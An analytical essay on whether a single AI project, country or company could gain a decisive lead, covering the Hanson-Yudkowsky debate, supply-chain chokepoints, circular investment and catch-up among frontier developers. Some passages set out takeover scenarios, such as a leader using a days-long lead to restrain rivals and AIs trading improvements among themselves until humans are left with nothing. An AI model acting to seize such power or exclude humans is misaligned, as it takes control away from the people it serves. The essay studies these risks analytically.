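In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and some later work. Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. By the end, Hanson thought they disagreed mainly about locality, meaning whether the gains from an improvement would stay with the system that made it.

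Yudkowsky later asked why, if knowledge has increasing returns, the country with the most knowledge hasn't pulled far ahead of the next one. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders, which is a spillover in the terms of the equations above. China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because no human innovations spilled over into the chimpanzee gene pool.

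The two disagreed about which of these cases AI projects would resemble. Yudkowsky expected few spillovers, for several reasons:

- AI designs were so varied that one system could not use what another had learned. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time form concepts in what amount to different languages, and even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange them.
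- A change to one system's code would be hard to transfer to a system with different code. An AI able to understand and adapt such a change could already do AI research itself, so rapid growth might start before any trade did.
- Leading projects might keep their methods secret, as hedge funds do.

Hanson replied that nearly every technology starts with many different designs and then settles on common standards, and that researchers had neglected sharing because they were writing papers, whereas commercial developers have good reason to build on each other's work. Hanson also thought that a capable AI would need a lot of accumulated content, more than anyone working alone could produce. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for building better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the future of computing unusually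 well, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Its tools still needed thousands of small improvements from a larger community.

On this view, a project could pull far ahead only through a rapid series of deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that would be far from enough. Competitors could also deliberately create spillovers by buying shares in one another, so that each gains if another wins.

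One of Yudkowsky's arguments does not depend on barriers to sharing. If the returns to self-improvement are large enough, a rival seven days behind may be too far behind to matter, because the leader can use those seven days to restrain it. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view on sharing. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and a world of many AIs improving together no longer seemed unthinkable to him, though he still leaned towards a single winner.

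Sharing in AI development since then has looked more like what Hanson predicted. The thousands of adapted models on Hugging Face build directly on what other developers' models have learned, which is the trade Yudkowsky considered unlikely. But people still arrange most of this exchange, so it tells us little about a system that finds its own improvements and reinvests them within days, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument about short lags addresses.

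Spillovers between AIs might also exclude humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could trade improvements freely with one another but not with human brains, which nobody can upgrade in the same way. The AIs would then form a strongly connected group with humans outside it. The human share could tend to zero even though no single AI would take over.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, through economic growth alone and without attacking anybody.

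The argument begins with accelerating growth. Today, a country cannot use its output to produce many more workers. If AI and robots could do all cognitive and physical work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce still more output. Davidson illustrates this with an equation equivalent to β = 2, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in size. At 3 percent annual growth, an economy 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has more than 99 percent of their combined output.

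Whether growth accelerates depends partly on spillovers between fields of research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden, and Korinek modelled these spillovers in 2026 as a network whose nodes are research sectors rather than rival actors. Suppose, as an invented example, that progress in chips is proportional to chip technology to the power 0.5 times software to the power 0.6, and that progress in software follows the same rule with chips and software swapped. Either field alone has a returns exponent of 0.5, but if they advance together the exponents add up to 1.1 and growth accelerates. If the 0.6 were 0.4, they would add up to 0.9 and growth would not accelerate. This calculation can show whether the whole economy speeds up, but not who gains, because one company might own both sectors or a hundred might share them.

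Hanson had warned against relying on a few feedback loops of this kind. In real economies, dozens of factors speed one another up, but growth usually remains steadily exponential because diminishing returns offset the feedback. The rest of the argument therefore depends most on the assumption that growth accelerates.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade makes a group of countries grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

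A lead in AI might provide this. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from 25 to about 73 percent, and China from 20 to about 67. Britain's rise is a single precedent and took four centuries, so it shows only that such a shift has happened before. The United States and its allies together already have slightly more than half of world output.

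No country is self-sufficient, however, and the supply chain for computer chips runs through many of them. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the losses from ending trade with the others. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

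A bloc that outgrew everyone else might itself split. In Davidson's example, 51 of 100 equal people leave the other 49 behind, and 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and within a single country a government could prevent the split.

### How fast technology spreads

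Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy leaders. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used American training techniques for its R1 model. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

Trade would probably spread the technology even if nobody stole it. AI systems can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run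 but raise its share of future world output. A faces the same choice in the two-actor example when it considers cutting B off. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort.

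In the comments on Forethought's essay, a reader who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress disagreed. The reader argued that people copy at human speed, so if AI makes the leader progress 100 times as fast, copying will still take months or years, and the product will be obsolete by the time it has been copied. The reader also expected spying to decline once AIs rather than people held the important secrets. Davidson answered that goods would also travel and spread through the economy faster, and that the copiers would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than invention, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

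Their disagreement comes down to whether spillovers speed up with the leader, as in the equations with φ, or continue at their old pace. It is easiest to see in terms of lags. Take two otherwise equal economies on the same path, with one six months behind:

| Time in which output doubles | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 50.3% |
| 1 year | 59% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 98% |

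If copying speeds up as much as growth does, the lag shrinks and the leader's share stays moderate. But if growth speeds up and the lag remains six months, the leader would end up with nearly everything, even though a six-month lag is hardly noticeable today.

The outcome then depends largely on which AI the followers can use. The commenter expected them to have far weaker systems during the months that mattered. Davidson conceded that six months could be a very large gap during a rapid burst of AI progress, perhaps too large for Germany to catch up by using Chinese AI. But the burst would eventually end, leaving Germany with roughly equal AI, and Germany could then catch up if industry still had many years of expansion ahead. Competing American developers might also sell Germany their best systems. Companies that are hard to replace, such as ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines,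 could demand a large share of the gains, and governments could tax what robots produced on their territory.

Even complete economic dominance might not give a country control over its rivals. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons limit what the United States can force it to do. A large enough lead in technology might remove that protection, but this does not follow from the growth equations.

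### Space and the single company

A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. Ordinarily, its share would fall once it reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson argues that it can keep its share if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy by then. Claims in proportion to output would only preserve the lead. The lead would grow only if the first to arrive could take more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether that is likely.

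In an appendix to the essay, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Davidson assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. If the machines can reproduce themselves every month, their value doubles nine times, to $512 trillion.

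The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The company would have only $8 trillion if doubling took three months, and about $1.7 trillion if it took a year, which was Davidson's own estimate for just after AI matches human abilities. Davidson later added that the nine months should start after AI has gone through a burst of self-improvement, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A company can also control what it sells more easily than a country can, so it would lose less through copying. But it would have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention throughout, and Davidson still considers the outcome unlikely.

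## Suppliers, chokepoints and concentration in the AI industry

A company trying to outgrow everyone else would still have to buy chips, and some steps in making them have only one supplier. Such a supplier can have power over much larger customers because of its place in the network.

### Power from position

A common measure of a node's position in a network is betweenness, the fraction of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. Suppose two groups of five firms can trade with each other only through a broker. Each firm is linked to the other four in its group, and one firm in each group is also linked to the broker. The broker has two links, fewer than any other firm, but its betweenness is 56 percent because 25 of the 45 pairs of other firms can reach each other only through it. The eight firms without a link to the broker have four links each and a betweenness of zero.

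If two of these ordinary firms, one from each group, then form a direct link, the broker keeps both of its links but its betweenness falls to 9 percent. Every remaining firm could still reach the other group if the broker disappeared. A chokepoint is a node that others cannot route around to get something they need. High betweenness is only a hint that a node might be one, because the route around it may be just one step longer.

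### States that control central nodes

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, applied this idea to world politics. They argue that global economic networks develop hubs through preferential attachment, network effects and the search for lower costs, and that states can then use these hubs against one another. A state can gather information from what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence more generally as an actor's ability to exploit its network position for a bargaining advantage.

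Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT to find organisations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. SWIFT's central position gave power mainly to the governments that could give it orders.

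A state can use a hub in this way only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. Farrell and Newman find that the United States, together with its allies, has both in financial messaging. On the internet it can collect information, but it has no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected such imbalances to shrink as more hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that a rival hub has to persuade many users to move at once. But they limit their claim to the short and medium term, and exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. They also describe how Germany tried to escape a chokepoint by working on wireless technology, because Britain controlled the undersea telegraph cables.

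### A map of the AI supply network

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected public reports of relationships between organisations in the AI industry:

1. They started from 36 model developers and searched Google for news of their deals and partnerships in every month from November 2022 to October 2026.
2. A language model read each of more than 13,000 documents twice and listed every pair of related organisations, with the type and direction of the relationship.
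3. They merged different names for the same organisation, then dropped rarely mentioned organisations and relationships that had ended or were unclear.
4. They counted each combination of pair, type and direction at most once a month.

This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

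Who comes first depends on the measure:

| Measure | What produces a high score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many connections | Google (1,345) |
| Betweenness | A place on many shortest paths | Google (0.163) |
| PageRank | Links from organisations that themselves score highly | OpenAI (0.051) |
| Two-step reach | Many organisations within two steps downstream | Nvidia (1,817) |
| SpringRank | A place near the start of the supply chain | TSMC (1.60) |

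Google sells cloud computing, chips and models and also invests in other developers, so it has ties in nearly every part of the industry. OpenAI probably leads on PageRank because other central companies supply and finance it. Nvidia's customers include the large cloud companies, which have many customers of their own. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has far fewer ties than any of these, but the organisations it supplies also supply others.

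Neither TSMC nor ASML is among the 15 organisations with the highest degree. All 15 were on the search's starting list of 36, so the ranking reflects the design of the search as well as the industry.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration using only established ties between companies, and 3,677 companies had at least one such tie. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and 1 if one company has them all.

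| Ties | Gini coefficient | Share of the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |
| Supply of goods and services | 0.831 | 79% | 40 |
| Investment | 0.780 | 73% | 83 |
| Data | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |

The last column is the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI for the whole network is only about 200 on a scale that runs to 10,000. This is compatible with a Gini of 0.835 because a few dozen large companies and thousands of tiny ones produce a very unequal distribution in which no single company dominates.

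Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 but then rose until mid-2026. They also cite a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, but a higher number means that ties are spread over more companies, which indicates less concentration. The most likely explanation for all three trends is that a growing group of large companies moved further ahead of the many small ones, without any single company pulling ahead of the group.

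None of these figures weights ties by value, so a chip contract worth billions counts the same as a small pilot project. They also depend on press coverage. Microsoft and OpenAI alone contribute at least 134 ties, because documents mentioned an investment between them in all 48 months, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

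Cen and colleagues' chokepoint analysis has a related weakness. They divided the network into communities of organisations with many shared contacts, then counted each organisation's contacts in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. For hardware ties alone, Nvidia is first with 165, AMD second with 48 and TSMC only eighth with 27. From these counts, they infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of the top organisations.

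But this count doesn't show whether customers have an alternative. A company that rents computing power from Google can often rent it from Microsoft or Amazon instead, whereas most makers of advanced AI chips depend on TSMC. A stricter test would be to remove each organisation from the network in turn and check which customers could no longer get what they need.

### Concentration layer by layer

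Market shares give a very different ranking from counts of ties. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each layer of the industry, from the use of finished models back to the minerals in chips:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Origin of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | OpenRouter |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group |
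| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | TrendForce |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | U.S. Geological Survey |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | ASML is the only maker |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Leading-edge lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu reports only that one firm supplies about 86 percent, which alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration at roughly 7,400.

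The index values are consistent with the market shares. Three memory suppliers with 57, 22 and 21 percent give exactly 4,174. Three cloud companies with 63 percent between them contribute at least 1,323 points, which leaves little for the rest, as expected if the other providers are small. The packaging figure is TSMC's 90 percent share squared and is less precise than it looks. If TSMC's share were 85 percent, the index would be about 7,200, and at 95 percent about 9,000. Most of the shares for the chip layers are estimates by market research firms, as Akimitsu acknowledges. The lithography figure is the most reliable because there is only one producer.

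The figure for model use is the least reliable. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, and many people who use AI never go through such a service, so concentration in AI use as a whole may well be higher. But it would have to be much higher to change the ranking. If one developer had 60 percent of all use and two others had 20 and 10 percent, the index would be 4,100, about half the figure for packaging.

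The index also depends on whether it is calculated by company or by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American ones released 68. The index is therefore about 4,000 by country, compared with about 490 by developer. Akimitsu's figure by country for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it is based on only 23 models. The index for minerals also treats all of a country's producers as one actor. This makes sense only if the government can control their exports, as China's did when it began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

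### Why a monopolist supplier need not dominate AI

Akimitsu separates a supplier's power over price from its power to withhold. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost C, a change in the input's price p changes that cost by

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx \theta\,\frac{\Delta p}{p}.$$

Suppose gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. A tenfold increase in its price would then raise the cost of the chip by only 0.9 percent. But if the chip can't be made without gallium, a complete halt in supply would stop production. The supplier's threat to cut off gallium is therefore strong, but carrying it out brings in no money and gives the supplier no AI models or users. A cutoff also affects only new production, since chips already installed keep working.

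A supplier whose product makes up a large part of the cost can take much more of the profit. Even then it has to share with any other monopolists in the chain. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a series of monopolists sells less, at a higher price, than a single firm that owns every stage. For example, let a machine maker sell to a chip maker, which sells to an AI developer. Each sets its price in that order, other costs are zero, and demand falls in a straight line as the final price rises. The results are:

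| | Three separate monopolists | One firm owning all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sold | 25 | 100 |
| Total profit | 44 | 100 |
| Machine maker's share of the profit | 57% | – |
| Chip maker's share | 29% | – |
| AI developer's share | 14% | – |

The machine maker earns the most, but all three keep a positive share. Total profit would more than double if one of them acquired the other two, so each has a reason to try.

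A supplier could also develop AI itself and refuse to sell to competing developers, which economists call foreclosure. This is the most direct route from a chokepoint to dominance. However, the supplier would lose its revenue from those customers, and governments would probably intervene. Nvidia develops its own models but still sells chips to other developers.

Governments can coerce suppliers, as they did with SWIFT. ASML has to obey Dutch law, and 92 percent of leading-edge processor manufacturing is in Taiwan. Suppliers also depend on one another. TSMC can't make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, and ASML has few other possible buyers for them. Either company could halt the other's business, but doing so would badly damage its own.

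Customers are also looking for substitutes. According to Lider's *Kružne milijarde*, OpenAI has arranged for Broadcom to supply ten gigawatts of custom chips, partly to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. AMD invested five billion dollars in Anthropic in July 2026 in connection with a purchase of two gigawatts of AMD chips. These deals weaken Nvidia's position much more than TSMC's, because any replacement chip that needs advanced packaging will most likely get it from TSMC too.

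How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how quickly others can build an alternative. Akimitsu finds that concentration in minerals comes mostly from processing rather than geology. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of its graphite. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and existing processing of that ore and of zinc could yield about five times current production without a new mine. Since China introduced its export controls, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in six countries.

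Other alternatives take longer. A new mine usually takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production, and the wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid is about five years. Investors may also hesitate to build, because a dominant supplier can cut its prices until a new competitor fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

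Using a chokepoint therefore encourages others to build around it, but the delay can still matter. If AI output normally doubled every year, a country whose output stayed flat for five years because it was cut off would end up with 1/32 of the output of a rival that started at the same level. The supplier might gain little from this, while a competitor that kept its supply could gain a decisive lead.

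### American controls on Nvidia chips

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. The rules vary by chip, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began deciding case by case on sales of some chips. Cen and colleagues' data include a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors in China.

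The case of Aivres Systems shows how hard it is to enforce such controls once the chips have left the country. Aivres is a Californian company and an indirect subsidiary of a Chinese firm in the Inspur group. The Commerce Department put Inspur on its list of restricted companies in March 2023 but did not list Aivres. According to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was for computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

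The reported recipients include two Malaysian companies that provide AI computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. The trade records do not show that anyone illegally sent restricted chips to China. The Chinese companies may not need to obtain the chips, because they can rent computing power from a cloud company that has them. In network terms, the cloud company is a second route to the same resource, which export controls leave open unless they also cover rental.

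The American government also doesn't fully know who the customers are. When Nvidia began reporting sales by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, it attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to companies based in China. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the shipping destination and the final user can all be in different places.

The controls also give China a reason to develop its own suppliers. Business Standard's *Ahead of Trump, Xi meeting, investors play both sides of AI divide* describes a race between the United States and China to build separate AI supply chains, and quotes an AI company's chief executive who thinks the restrictions could help Chinese technology companies. If China succeeded, the United States would lose much of its power to cut off Chinese developers, and a shortage in one supply chain would affect the other less.

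### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppliers can also increase their influence by buying shares in the developers that depend on them. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. In February 2026, for example, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with conditions on the rest. Under the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing contract for Amazon's cloud services, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026).

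Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, studied 1,246 AI firms over the years 2021 to 2025. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* gives their main results:

- Other AI firms provided 55.2 percent of the money that AI firms received from investors.
- Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of the deals between AI firms but 46.4 percent of their value.
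- In 64 percent of the circular relationships, a company invested in its own customer.
- Among suppliers and customers in computing and infrastructure, 15.2 percent of relationships also involved financing. In a broad sample of American companies, 3.3 percent involved a shareholding.

The share of value is probably too high an estimate of the money that goes round in a circle, because the economists count a whole funding round as circular even if only one of ten investors also trades with the recipient.

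Announced sums can also differ greatly from what is paid. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to 100 billion dollars in OpenAI. According to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, Nvidia's chief executive later called this figure "never a commitment", and the company bought a stake for 30 billion dollars instead. Liu and Mishra report in *Who's paying whom?* that Nvidia will also guarantee up to 105 billion dollars for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

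Suppose a supplier invests ten billion dollars in a customer, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips, and the chips cost three billion to make. The supplier has spent a net three billion in cash and holds shares it bought for ten billion. If nobody else would have bought the chips, the shares effectively cost it only three billion. But if chips are scarce and another customer would have paid ten billion in cash for them, the shares effectively cost the full ten billion. Circular investment therefore gives a supplier the most extra influence when demand from other customers is weak, which is also when the shares are riskiest.

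So far, the suppliers have spread their investments among competing developers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and Amazon has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. This resembles the cross-ownership that Hanson suggested for competitors. The suppliers also have a reason to keep several developers in business, since a single dominant developer could demand lower prices or design its own chips.

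These deals also have ordinary commercial reasons. A chip supplier can see how quickly a customer uses its products, so it can judge the customer's prospects better than a bank. iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026) quotes an analyst at the bank ING who sees no systemic risk, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are financially strong.

If a customer fails, a supplier that owns shares in it can lose both its sales to that customer and the value of the shares. Mint's *Is the flurry of circular AI deals a win-win* compares the AI deals with those of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent its customers billions of dollars during the late-1990s boom. Lucent's sales grew rapidly until the customers went bankrupt and it had to write off the loans. Nvidia mostly buys shares instead of making loans, so it gains more if its customers succeed, but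 its guarantee for the Ohio data centre exposes it to the kind of loss Lucent suffered.

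## Leads and catch-up among frontier AI developers

Outsiders can see which AI developer's public model scores highest on a given day, how many months a rival takes to match it, and roughly what the companies earn and spend. They cannot observe a developer's returns exponent or how much it learns from its rivals. In 2026 developers began to disclose how much their own AI speeds up their research, which is the nearest thing to evidence on returns to size.

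### Turnover at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

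The lead changed just as quickly in the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

A company's position can last longer than that of any one of its models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and three points ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic therefore lost the lead and regained it with a new release, which the ageing model allows for any company that keeps improving its products. These rankings also measure something close to fitness, not share. A one-point lead usually lasts only a few weeks, so it can attract new users only briefly.

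### How far behind the followers are

Catch-up is clearest in open-weight models, because anyone can test them. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares the date a developer released a model's weights with the date a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives the results for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

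Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released. The other 29 days accumulated afterwards, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Lags measured on release day therefore understate the typical lag. They also vary considerably: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months on the general index in May 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months in a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a somewhat smaller gap in cybersecurity, with recent open models performing like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of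 2025.

It is less clear whether the followers are still gaining. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked near 10 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* reports Mozilla's calculation that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026, so the extrapolation looks fragile.

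These figures all compare the best open model with the best closed model, regardless of developer. The gap between one closed developer and the next is usually shorter, as the seven-week reigns suggest. A model that matches another's score may also be less usable as a product. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and that the best open model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the leader.

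### What unreleased models hide

Public rankings leave out models that developers use only internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October.

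Suppose a leader finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a rival matches the model three months after the release. The public lag is three months, but the leader had the capability five months before its rival did. If two closed developers both hold models back, the public lag differs from the actual lead only by the gap between their delays.

For open-weight developers, the bias can go the other way, because an index that dates models from the publication of their weights counts the wait between announcement and publication as a lag in capability. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that this wait has generally lengthened, and that it was 96 days for Llama 3.1.

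### From a lag to a ratio

A lag in months becomes a ratio of sizes once one knows how fast the relevant quantity grows. If it grows by a factor G each year and the follower is on the same path L months behind, the leader's size divided by the follower's is

$$R = G^{L/12}.$$

| Growth per year | Ratio at 3 months | Leader's share of the two | Ratio at 6.5 months | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
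| 3.3-fold | 1.3 | 57% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 59% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 64% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 76% | 12 | 92% |

The first row uses the growth of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, as reported by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The fourfold row uses the annual growth of Anthropic's spending on computing, and the tenfold row uses the annual growth of its revenue over several years. No developer's resources have grown a hundredfold in a year at close to their present size, so the last row applies only if growth becomes much faster. At today's rates, a developer with a three-month lead has less than twice the resources of the one behind it.

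The formula needs a quantity whose ratios are meaningful, such as computing power, revenue or the number of tasks that a company's agents complete. Index scores don't qualify, because a score of 368 rather than 337 doesn't mean that a model can do 9 percent more work.

A lag in revenue can also differ greatly from a lag in capability. Closed providers earned 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure quoted by Tom's Hardware. Open providers would have to increase their revenue 24-fold to match that amount. Even if their revenue grew tenfold a year, this would take about 17 months, several times longer than any recent estimate of the capability lag.

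### How much AI speeds up its own development

The obvious source of a returns exponent above 1 is a model that helps to build its successor.

OpenAI's researchers already hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, reports that agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. By October, the agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

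The effect on the models themselves looks much smaller. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is about 17 percent more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. An average over more than a year would miss most of a speed-up that began in the summer, but there is also reason to expect AI to speed up model progress less than it speeds up individual research tasks. The first report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power also limits progress. If AI made half of all research work ten times as fast and didn't change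 the rest, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast.

The estimated effect is larger at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes around 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

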